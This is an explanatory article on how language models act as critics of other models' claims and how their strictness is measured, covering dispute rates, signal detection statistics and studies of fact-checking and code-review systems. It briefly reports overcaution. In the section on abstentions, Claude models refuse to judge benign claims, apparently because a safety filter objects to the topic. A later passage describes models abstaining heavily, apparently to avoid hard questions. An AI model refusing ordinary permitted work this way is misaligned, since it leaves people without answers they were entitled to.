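# Language models as critics of other models' claims, and how their strictness is measured

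## What a model critic does when it checks a claim

A model critic is a large language model that checks whether a statement, usually one written by another model, is wrong. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently about almost any subject. Their false sentences read as smoothly as their true ones, so a reader can't spot the errors from the writing alone. People can look things up, but models now write far more than anyone has time to check, so a second model is used to do the checking.

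Critics usually work on claims. A claim is a single statement that someone could check separately from the rest of a text. A critic disputes a claim (programmers say it "flags" one) when its verdict is that the claim is wrong or unsupported. Critics vary a lot in how readily they do this, and that readiness is their strictness. A strict critic tends to look impressive because it disputes many claims, but that doesn't make it a good critic.

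### One answer, start to finish

Suppose someone asks a model about the Suez Canal and gets this: "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea, and ships pass through three sets of locks on the way." The part about locks is wrong. The Suez Canal runs at sea level and has none, unlike the Panama Canal. A second reader is useful for errors like this because nothing in the sentence looks odd.

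The system around the critic first cuts the answer into claims, often with another call to a language model:

1. The Suez Canal opened in 1869.
2. The Suez Canal links the Mediterranean with the Red Sea.
3. Ships in the Suez Canal pass through three sets of locks.

Claim 2 no longer says "it", because a critic that sees only that claim can't tell what "it" refers to. How finely to split an answer into claims is partly a matter of taste, but the choice affects any figure calculated per claim. For example, if someone split claim 3 into "the canal has locks" and "there are three sets of them", the answer would have two wrong claims out of four instead of one out of three.

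Next, the critic needs something to check the claim against. The system can give it an encyclopedia passage, a search tool, or nothing, in which case the critic has only what it learned in training. Evidence can lead a critic to drop an objection as well as raise one. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, sells AI reviewers that read a proposed change to a program before the programmers adopt it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case in which one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another reviewer can open files outside the proposed change, and one of those files showed that the app already handled missing products, which was reason enough to drop the warning.

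The critic then gives its verdict, choosing from answers fixed in advance because free prose is hard to count. A common scale is "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough evidence". If the passage on the canal gives the year and the two seas but doesn't mention locks, the critic should label claim 3 "not enough evidence", which also counts as a dispute.

There is a finer scale inside the model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked their models whether an answer contained flaws. They could then ignore the word that came out and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and to "No", and from these they computed a score:

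Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Suppose claim 3, about the locks, gets 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", so its score is 0.75. The claim about the Red Sea scores 0.10, and the remaining claim scores 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the critic disputes only the claim about the locks. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make it dispute none of the claims, while lowering it to 0.08 would make it dispute the Red Sea claim as well. The statistic c measures where the critic's threshold lies. The statistic d′ measures its detection skill, which is how well it tells wrong claims from correct ones at any threshold.

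Someone also has to decide how to combine the verdicts on individual claims. One disputed claim might fail the whole answer or only lower its score. If there are several critics, their votes must be counted too. GitHub's cheapest setting, Lite, runs four AI reviewers, groups their reports about the same issue and publishes a comment only when enough reviewers have raised that issue.

Last, the system acts on the result. It can show the reader a warning next to the sentence about locks, pass the answer to a person, or send it back for repair. GitHub (2026) sells the repair loop as Critique, part of Copilot Fusion, a service that chooses models for a programmer. One model drafts, a second reviews the draft without being able to edit it, and the first revises. Such a loop needs a way to stop. The course slides in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* cap the number of rounds and let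 the model that wrote the code dispute an objection if it can cite evidence, such as an existing test that covers a case the reviewer called untested. If a serious objection remains after the last round, a person gets the exact disagreement and decides.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A claim is either wrong or correct, and the critic either disputes it or accepts it, so four things can happen.

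| | Critic disputes the claim | Critic accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | hit | miss |
| Claim is correct | false alarm | correct acceptance |

This table gives three rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong claims that the critic disputes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct claims that it disputes. Precision is the share of disputed claims that are wrong.

A hundred answers like the one about the canal would contain 100 wrong claims and 200 correct ones. Suppose a critic disputes 60 of the wrong claims and 20 of the correct ones. Its hit rate is 60/100, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate is 20/200, or 10%. Its precision is 75%, because 60 of its 80 disputes were right.

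"Positive" here means a dispute, much as a positive medical test means that the test found something. Some papers instead treat a correct answer as the positive. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), for example, refers to "false positives" among the responses that its labels count as correct. This choice can make the same critic look a good deal better. If acceptances of correct claims count as the successes, the critic above has a "recall" (the usual name for the hit rate) of 180/200, or 90%, and a precision of 180/220, or about 82%.

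Suppose four critics vote on each claim. Each disputes 60% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If at least two must agree before a dispute stands, the group disputes 82% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, which is better than a single critic on both counts. If at least three must agree, the group disputes 48% of wrong claims and 0.4% of correct ones. Real models share mistakes, which moves all four figures closer to the single critic's 60% and 10%.

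GitHub has measured both precision and hit rate for its own reviewers. Help Net Security reported that the middle setting, Balanced, had a precision of 75%, meaning that 75% of its comments pointed to real issues. GitHub estimated the hit rate, the share of issues caught, at 57% for Lite, 61% for Balanced and 67% for Max, the most thorough setting. The hit rates can only be estimates, because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. They are also only roughly comparable, since GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, and the other two on 1.4 million proposed changes that included outside ones. The median Max review cost $7.90 and the median Lite review $0.19, so Max cost about forty times as much for a hit rate ten points higher.

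The missing measurement is the false-alarm rate. A code reviewer comes up with its own complaints rather than accepting or disputing a given list of claims. Calculating the rate would require counting the sound things it could have complained about but didn't, and there is no natural way to count them.

### Judges, graders and reward models

Other kinds of checker look like critics, and people use the names loosely.

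A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If a rival to the canal answer makes the same mistake about the locks and also gets the year wrong, the judge should pick the canal answer. Unless its instructions allow "neither", the judge can't reject both, so its choice doesn't show whether the winning answer is true.

A grader with a reference answer has an easier task than a critic, because it only has to compare the response with that answer. Often it need not be a language model at all. Luo and colleagues labelled answers to maths problems by checking whether the final number matched, and labelled code by running tests on it. This method requires someone to have settled the question beforehand, so graders can help test critics but can seldom replace them.

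A reward model gives an answer a score, which developers use in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. A score of 3.1 doesn't identify any particular claim in the answer, and by itself it doesn't show whether the answer is good. If someone set a threshold and treated every answer below it as disputed, the reward model would become a crude critic of whole answers, with hits and false alarms.

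Product labels don't reliably show which kind a model is. Copilot Fusion has a second workflow, Cascade, that uses what GitHub calls a "judge model". This model is a critic, because it looks at one draft and either accepts it or hands the task to a stronger model.

### When checking is easier than answering

Using a language model to check another model's claims assumes that the critic can catch errors that it, or a model much like it, would also make. It is not obvious why this should work.

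Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The clearest example is a computer science puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that make every clause in a long formula true. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations. Finding one that works may take a long search, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the clauses, and one false clause is enough to show that it fails. Saunders and colleagues used 3-SAT as one of their test tasks for this sort of reason, since the critic only had to name a clause that the answer left unsatisfied. They also relied on the fact that a person can confirm a bug more easily than find it. So even when a bug is hard for the critic to find, its objection may be easy to verify.

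This argument favours disputes over acceptances, because a critic can refute an answer by finding one bad clause but must check every clause before accepting it.

Many questions aren't like 3-SAT. Another test task was adding two six-digit numbers, where the critic had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. It probably can't do that without more or less redoing the sum. Factual claims raise a different problem. A model that says the Suez Canal has locks, because its training left it confusing Suez with the Panama Canal, will probably accept the same claim when it checks it, unless someone gives it a source to read.

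Luo and colleagues found that models were worse at judging whether an answer was correct on the questions they were least certain about. To measure uncertainty, they sampled many answers to the same question (64 for maths problems) and divided the count of the second most common answer by the count of the most common. If 40 samples agree on one answer and 16 on the runner-up, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio near 1 means the model is split almost evenly between its top two answers. Models had particular trouble judging their own answers. The models date from 2023 and the accuracy figures are long out of date, but the pattern has an obvious cause that better models may not remove. Whatever made a question hard to answer is still there when the model checks an answer to it.

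One remedy is to use a critic from a different developer's family of models. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a GitHub feature called Rubber Duck that does this. If a programmer works with one of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviews the work, on the theory that models with different training have different blind spots. GitHub later tested mixed families on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. With $3 to spend per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3%. The theory seems right, with a gain of about five percentage points.

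### From summaries to code review

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to train models as critics. Using examples written by people, they trained models to write short summaries of some aspect of a text and then criticise them. They separated four tasks: judging whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether a description is valid, and repairing the answer. The model had to produce a criticism when asked, even if the answer was perfect, so they used its yes-or-no score on whether the answer had a flaw to decide whether to ask for one. Simply telling a model to find what's wrong with a text skips that check.

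People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. As models grew, however, their written criticisms showed no clear sign of catching up with their yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their criticisms leave out.

One of their examples also shows that a critic that checks a summary claim by claim will not find what the summary leaves out. The summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

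Luo and colleagues followed in 2023 with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covering maths, code and general questions. They chose convincing wrong answers. Only the large models did noticeably better than guessing. A year later, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a critic for code.

By late 2026, using one AI to check another's output is ordinary. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research by the firm GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and some leaders now use a second AI as a check. Programmers have gone much further, as the title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates.

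*「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises a company post about how Anthropic has built its own programming around critics. According to the post, Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Several agents (models that work through a task with tools) look for bugs in each change, and other agents vote on every finding. A finding that survives the vote blocks the change until someone fixes it or gives a reason to dismiss it. A low-risk change needs no human approval, an ordinary one needs one person, and the riskiest need two. From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by over 40%. This is the company's description of its own product, and the critics work alongside automated tests and staged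 releases, so it is unclear how much they contributed to these results.

Checking claims with a model is easy to do badly. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company first tried several ready-made AI review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a company of its size. Its engineers next pasted a code change into a rough prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that weren't there, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. The system they then built runs up to seven specialised reviewers on each change, and a coordinating model removes duplicate complaints and decides how serious each one really is.

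## Dispute rate: how often a critic objects

A critic's dispute rate, D, is the share of the claims it checks that it disputes. A critic that checks 300 claims and disputes 80 of them has a dispute rate of about 27%. This is the easiest measure of strictness to get, because it only requires counting verdicts and can be calculated without knowing which claims are wrong.

It is harder to say what the number means. Suppose a critic checks N claims and a share e of them is wrong. There are eN wrong claims, and the critic disputes a share H of those. There are (1 − e)N correct claims, and it disputes a share F of those. Adding the two kinds of dispute and dividing by N gives

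D = eH + (1 − e)F

In the hundred canal answers, one claim in three was wrong, and the critic had a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The dispute rate is therefore D = 1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.267, which matches the critic's 80 disputes out of 300 claims.

The dispute rate D depends on the claims' error rate e as well as on the critic's H and F. If the same critic checks better answers, in which only 5% of claims are wrong, its dispute rate drops to 12.5%. If 60% are wrong, it rises to 40%. A company that switched to a better writing model and saw disputes fall from 40% to 12.5% might think its critic had become less strict, even though the critic hadn't changed.

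The formula can also be written as D = F + e(H − F). When no claims are wrong, every dispute is a false alarm and D equals F. When nearly all are correct, most disputes can still be false alarms. In the 5% case, correct claims account for 9.5 of the 12.5 percentage points, so about three quarters of the critic's disputes are mistaken.

Very different critics can also share a dispute rate. Each of these three checks a batch in which a third of the claims are wrong:

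| Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dispute rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never disputes a correct claim | 80% | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| The critic from the canal example | 60% | 10% | 27% | 75% |
| Disputes claims at random | 27% | 27% | 27% | 33% |

H and F can also vary for the same critic, since some errors are harder to spot than others. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, medical experts scored a system that checks the individual claims in a model's medical answers. Its hit rate was 78% and its false-alarm rate was 4% on one set of questions, compared with 47% and close to zero on another. If a tenth of the claims in each set had been wrong, the system would have disputed about 11% of claims in the first and 5% in the second.

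When several critics judge the same claims, the claims' error rate is the same for every critic, so any difference in D must come from H, F or both.

### Five systems, the same thousand claims

Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Beyond Benchmarks*, using the 1,000 most recent suitable claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform, all from May 2026 or later. They gave the claims to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All five could search the web.

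Lenz had first rewritten each claim as a neutral sentence. An earlier version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) gives an example from a previous batch, in which a user's outburst about Canadian authorities "throwing Christians in jail" became a claim, with a date, that the authorities had jailed people for publicly quoting the Bible because of their beliefs.

Each system had to write a few sentences of reasoning, choose a verdict and rate its confidence in that verdict. The five verdicts were "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False", and the systems could not abstain. The prompt defined each verdict. For instance, "Mostly True" meant largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions, and "Mixed" meant that a claim had both accurate and inaccurate elements. Nobody had labelled the claims as right or wrong, so the results measure how often each system objected and how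 often the systems agreed, but not which of them was right.

Claude gave no usable verdict on three claims, so these figures cover the remaining 997. The five systems disagreed on 63% of them and all chose the same verdict on the rest. On 40% of the 997 claims, the two verdicts furthest apart were neighbours on the scale, such as "True" and "Mostly True", and on 23% they were at least two steps apart. On 34 claims, or 3%, one system chose "True" and another chose "False".

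One of those 34 was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Gemini called it true, Claude and Grok called it mostly true, and GPT and Sonar called it false. A single exception makes a claim about "every country" false, but a lenient reader might treat the exception as a minor caveat, so five systems could disagree on a claim like this even with the same facts.

Jordanov and colleagues summarised the agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's α, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

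α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from reassigning all the verdicts to the claims at random. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and an α of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would under random assignment. Suppose two critics each dispute 50 of 100 claims, and their verdicts differ on 10. Random assignment would make them differ on about 50, so α is about 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. If each critic disputes only 10 claims and they still differ on 10, random assignment would produce only about 18 differences, and α falls below 0.5. Both pairs of critics agree on 90% of claims, but the second pair would agree on most claims by chance, because most of their verdicts are acceptances.

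The Lenz team used a version of α for ordered scales, in which a disagreement between "True" and "False" counts for more than one between "True" and "Mostly True". They got 0.77, which means the systems disagreed 23% as much as chance would predict (this is unrelated to the 23% of claims above). Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, advised relying on ratings only when α is at least 0.80 and drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. So the five systems were clearly responding to the same things in the claims, but they weren't interchangeable.

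A single α can't distinguish between two reasons critics might disagree. They might have different views about which claims are doubtful, or they might rank the claims identically from most to least doubtful and differ only in strictness, which is how much doubt it takes to move them from "True" to "Mostly True".

### Where the scale is cut

These are the verdicts that each system gave, as shares of the 997 claims:

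| System | True | Mostly True | Mixed | Mostly False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 26% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 18% |

To get a dispute rate from this, someone has to decide which verdicts count as disputes. There are four places to cut a five-step scale, and each gives every system a different dispute rate:

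| System | Only "False" | "Mostly False" or worse | "Mixed" or worse | Anything below "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 25% | 28% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 28% | 33% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13% | 23% | 30% | 49% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 11% | 27% | 39% | 68% |

(These come from rounded percentages, so some may be off by a point.)

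How strict each of the five systems looks depends on which verdicts count as disputes. If only "False" counts, Gemini is the strictest and Sonar the most lenient, but the two swap places if anything below "True" counts. If "Mixed" or worse counts, Sonar has the highest dispute rate, at 39%, and Grok the lowest, at 28%. With the cutoff at "Mostly False", the five rates are within five points of each other, which would suggest that the systems are about equally strict.

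The reversal happens because the systems spread their verdicts differently. Gemini gave one of the two extreme verdicts to 83% of claims, while Sonar did so for 43%. Sonar's verdicts expressed small reservations about many claims but flatly rejected few. Which system is stricter therefore depends on how serious a fault must be to count.

The same pattern appeared in May, when Jordanov tested five systems on a different batch of claims with a four-step scale. Gemini 3 Pro without search called 40% of claims false, the highest share of the five, and Claude Opus 4.7 called 17% false, the lowest. But Claude rated 62% of claims below "True", compared with 46% for Gemini. Since the claims, models and labels all changed between the two studies, the reversal probably isn't specific to one batch.

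The cutoff for counting a claim as disputed should depend on what the system does with disputed claims. If it deletes them, only "False" or "Mostly False" seems serious enough to count. If it just adds a note for the reader, a minor caveat might be worth noting too. For general purposes, "Mixed" or worse is a reasonable cutoff, because the prompt defined "Mixed" claims as partly inaccurate. Researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one that makes either Gemini or Sonar look like the strictest critic.

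Moving the cut also changes which claims count as wrong, and therefore the error rate e. If a claim with a minor omission counts as wrong, e goes up, and H and F have to be measured against the new definition. A hit rate measured only on outright falsehoods can't be combined with a dispute rate that includes caveats.

A critic asked for a simple yes or no must still either accept or dispute each slightly inaccurate claim, and different critics may treat the same claim differently. The results don't show where each critic set its threshold.

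Splitting claims more finely and checking each part separately can avoid the need to decide what "Mixed" means. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and has three sets of locks" deserves a "Mixed" as a whole, but each half has a clear answer. Splitting doesn't help with claims like the one about slavery, where the doubt is about how strictly to read a single statement.

### What the Lenz figures can't show

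Without ground truth, a critic's quality can't be inferred from its dispute rate, which depends on three unknowns: the share of claims that are false, the share of false claims the critic disputes (its hit rate), and the share of true claims it disputes (its false-alarm rate). Gemini, for example, rated 23% of claims "False". If a quarter of the claims were false, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4% would produce that figure, and 87% of Gemini's disputes would be right. If only a tenth were false, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 15% would produce the same figure, but only 41% of the disputes would be right. Jordanov and colleagues suspect that most of the claims were true, but they can't confirm it until people label them.

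The claims also came from people, who tend to ask a fact-checker about things they already doubt. Claims taken from a model's answers would have a different error rate and different kinds of error, so a critic that disputed 39% of people's claims might dispute a much higher or lower percentage of a chatbot's. The comparison between systems may apply to a chatbot's claims better than the percentages do, but that is a guess.

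The Claude Fable 5 row in the table combines results from two models. Fable 5 failed to give a valid answer on 145 of the 1,000 claims, so the researchers reran those on Claude Opus 4.8 and reported the results under Fable 5's name. The gap between the strictest and most lenient systems at "Mixed" or worse is only 11 points, so the substitution could affect the comparison.

Gemini's row has a different weakness, because the researchers had no setting to stop it from using Lenz's website as a source, as they did for the other four systems. But only 10 of the 5,000 runs cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim, too few to change much. A bigger problem is that the researchers ran each system on each claim only once. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from variation in a single system's answers rather than from differences between systems.

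Lenz sells fact-checking and Jordanov is its chief executive, so a finding that general-purpose AI systems can't agree on the facts is good for the company's business. But Lenz published the verdicts on each claim, so anyone can check the counts, and the reversal between Gemini and Sonar doesn't obviously benefit Lenz.

### Undefined labels and no "cannot tell"

Jordanov's earlier study found more disagreement. It had five systems label each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", without defining the labels or letting the systems explain their answers. Three of the systems had no access to search. The five systems were not unanimous on 67% of claims, and α was 0.639. On 21% of claims, one system answered "True" while another answered "False".

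Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News mainly complained that the labels overlapped, since a misleading statement can be true, and that it was unclear which label fit a mostly false claim. The programmer Simon Willison also pointed to a claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on May 18, 2026. A model without search couldn't know about something so recent, so the only honest answer was that it couldn't verify the claim. The prompt didn't allow that answer, so the models had to guess.

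Jordanov, posting as kostaj in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, replied that he had originally included an "Abstain" option but removed it because some models used it heavily, and he felt they were doing so to avoid hard questions. He also noted that the two systems with search still gave different verdicts on 42% of claims. Lack of search therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, though undefined labels might explain a good part of the rest.

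The later study fixed most of this. It defined its labels, replaced "Misleading" with "Mixed" and "Mostly False", asked for reasoning before the verdict and gave every system search. The share of claims that one system labeled "True" and another labeled "False" dropped from 21% to 3%. The drop may not be due to the better prompt alone, because the study also used newer models and new claims, and its scale let systems label nearly false claims "Mostly False". In May, GPT-5.4 called 30% of claims false. In the later study, GPT-5.6 Sol called 14% false and another 14% mostly false. The new scale seems to have split the old "False" category in two, but we can't be sure because the claims also changed.

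The models still could not abstain. Jordanov and colleagues argued that models differ in their willingness to abstain, so a refusal from one can't be compared with a confident mistake from another, and that a refusal gives nothing useful to a person asking about a claim. A model could instead indicate uncertainty through its confidence score. This argument works for comparing verdicts, but less well for critics in ordinary use, because someone deciding whether to publish a claim benefits from knowing that it can't be verified. One commenter said that the teams they worked with used abstentions to decide which cases to send to a person.

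### Counting abstentions

When a critic can abstain, its dispute rate depends on whether abstentions count toward the total. Suppose one critic checks 100 claims, disputes 24, accepts 46 and abstains on 30, while a second critic never abstains and disputes 30 of the same claims. The first critic's dispute rate is 24% if abstentions count and about 34% if they don't, so it can rank below or above the second critic, whose rate is 30%.

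| How abstentions count | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptances | 24% | 30% |
| As disputes | 54% | 30% |
| Left out of the count | 34% | 30% |

The first critic is more lenient than the second by one method and stricter by the other two.

Leaving out abstentions usually biases a comparison of dispute rates. Critics are likely to abstain on hard claims, so the first critic's 34% covers an easier set of 70 claims, while the second critic's 30% covers all 100. A fairer comparison would use both critics' verdicts on the same 70.

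Whether an abstention should count as a dispute depends on why the critic abstained. If the critic searched and found no support for the claim, the abstention is a dispute. But if it abstained because the claim is about last week's news and it has no search tool, it hasn't found anything wrong with the claim. Counting that abstention as a dispute would overstate the critic's strictness.

Critics sometimes abstain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The web edition of *Beyond Benchmarks* lists the three claims that the researchers had to drop. Both Claude models refused to judge a claim that a PlayStation 4 running a certain software version can be jailbroken, probably because a safety filter objected to the topic, and a claim about two chemicals and a citrus bacterium, for no obvious reason. The answer on the third claim, about where marsupial mice live in Australia, broke off before the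 verdict. None of these outcomes is evidence against the claim, and counting them as disputes would make a critic with an oversensitive safety filter look rigorous.

The safest approach is to report disputes, acceptances and abstentions as separate shares of all claims, and to list refusals and technical failures separately from "not enough evidence". Evaluators can also report a single dispute rate, as long as they explain how they counted abstentions.

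### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on claims with known answers

An older experiment used claims that people had already checked, so it shows how much a dispute rate can leave out. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political statements on six steps from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". They took 500 claims from each step. The models could also answer "uncertain".

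In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (2024), Quelle and Bovet report that, without web search, GPT-3.5 judged claims false in 58.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 22.89%. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as strict.

The figures probably count only the single verdict "false". Quelle and Bovet also reported how often each model landed on the correct half of the scale, with the three lowest ratings grouped as false and the three highest, including "half true", grouped as true. If every claim got a verdict on one side or the other, those results imply the following rates:

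| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 33% | 58% |

Half of the sampled claims fall in the lower three ratings, so the error rate is 50% and the formula for GPT-3.5 gives 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.57, or about 71%. The gap between the models shrinks from 35 points to 13 when all three lower verdicts count as disputes. Any "uncertain" answers would shift these figures somewhat.

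GPT-3.5 was still stricter than GPT-4, but it caught almost no additional errors. It disputed about 400 more claims, and PolitiFact had rated roughly 375 of those at least half true.

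## Detection skill and threshold

A critic's dispute rate depends on both how well it tells wrong claims from correct ones and how much doubt it needs before it objects. Signal detection theory measures these separately.

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, such as whether people can hear a faint tone. It applies to any task in which someone must tell two kinds of thing apart using imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives jury verdicts and factory inspection as examples. The paper also describes how, in 1949, the Radiological Society of North America heard that radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently. Researchers later traced the disagreement to some radiologists reporting disease more readily than others. Radiologists then learned to read images twice, first picking out anything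 suspicious and then re-examining those images with a stricter standard.

### Apparent fault

The theory assumes that each claim has some amount of apparent fault to the critic, and that the critic disputes a claim when this amount is above the critic's threshold. For a language model, the amount might be the score that Saunders and colleagues computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The theory also works when nobody can observe apparent fault directly.

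Wrong claims look faultier than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some true claims sound odd and some false ones sound ordinary. If apparent faultiness follows a bell curve in each group, the curve for wrong claims sits further to the right. The hit rate H is the share of wrong claims above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct claims above it. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both rates. To catch more errors without more false alarms, a critic has to get better at distinguishing the two groups, which moves the curves further apart.

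Detection skill and threshold can both be calculated from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, which has its peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. By symmetry, z(0.10) is −1.28, and z(0.50) is 0. In Excel, this function is NORMSINV.

Here d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the critic has no skill. The distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks is c, which is negative for a critic that disputes readily and positive for a lenient one. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these signs, as does counting an acceptance as the hit.

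Here is one critic, with a d′ of 1.81, at five thresholds:

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dispute rate if 20% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | 46% | 3% | 12% |
| +0.38 | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 31% |
| −0.38 | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| −1.00 | 97% | 54% | 63% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the critic disputes nothing, to the top right, where it disputes everything. A critic with no skill has a curve that follows the straight diagonal between those corners, and more skill bends the curve towards the top left. The area under the curve is another measure of skill, and is 0.5 for a critic that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. This critic's area is 0.90, so given one wrong claim and one correct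 claim picked at random, it would find more fault with the wrong one 90% of the time.

### Three critics

Critics A, B and C check the same 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. A disputes 180 of the wrong claims and 240 of the correct ones. B disputes 140 wrong claims and 80 correct ones. C disputes 42% of the claims at random.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% | 42% |
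| Dispute rate | 42% | 22% | 42% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| Precision | 43% | 64% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 86% | 55% |

For A, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524. Their difference, d′, is 1.806, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.379. For B, the two z-values are 0.524 and −1.282, so d′ is also 1.806, but c is 0.379. A and B are two settings of the critic in the previous table, and lowering B's threshold would turn it into A.

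A and C have the same dispute rate, but A finds nine out of ten errors, while C does no better than chance.

B's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is twelve points higher than A's. This doesn't show that B is the better critic, since a critic that accepted everything would score 80% and also beat A. Most of these claims are correct, so accuracy depends mainly on accepting correct claims. If half the claims were wrong, A and B would both have an accuracy of 80%, and if 80% were wrong, A would have 86% and B 74%. With half the claims wrong, B's disputes would still be right more often than A's, at 88% against 75%, because B needs stronger signs of error before it disputes a claim. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

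Applying the same formulas to the earlier PolitiFact rates gives GPT-3.5 a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of −0.6, compared with 1.4 and −0.3 for GPT-4. The lower d′ means that GPT-3.5 was also worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### Judging whether an agent finished the job

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured hits and false alarms for 27 models on a harder kind of checking, judging computer-use agents, which perform tasks by clicking and typing as a person would. Each model received the record of one run and had to decide whether the agent had carried out its instructions.

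The team built its own test environments, with realistic files and accounts, covering the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. People wrote about 1,500 candidate instructions, and other annotators threw out any that were ambiguous or impossible, leaving about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and when they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. This left 1,019 runs, of which 57% were failures. A run counted as a failure even if the agent's answer was correct, unless the agent had obtained or checked that answer in the environment. The judges' prompt included the same rule.

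The judges saw the last five screenshots of a run and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Sun and colleagues plotted each judge by its recall on failures (the share of failed runs it caught) and its recall on successes (the share of successful runs it accepted). If a "fail" verdict counts as a dispute, recall on failures is H and recall on successes is 1 − F. c is 0 when the two recalls are equal, so the diagonal of the plot separates strict judges from lenient ones.

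Most judges were on the lenient side. They accepted nearly every successful run and many failed ones too. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, was strict, and the strictest judge of all caught 92% of failures but accepted only 73% of successes. The most accurate judges were close to the diagonal. The following figures for six of the 27 use the published recalls, with d′ and c calculated from them:

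| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
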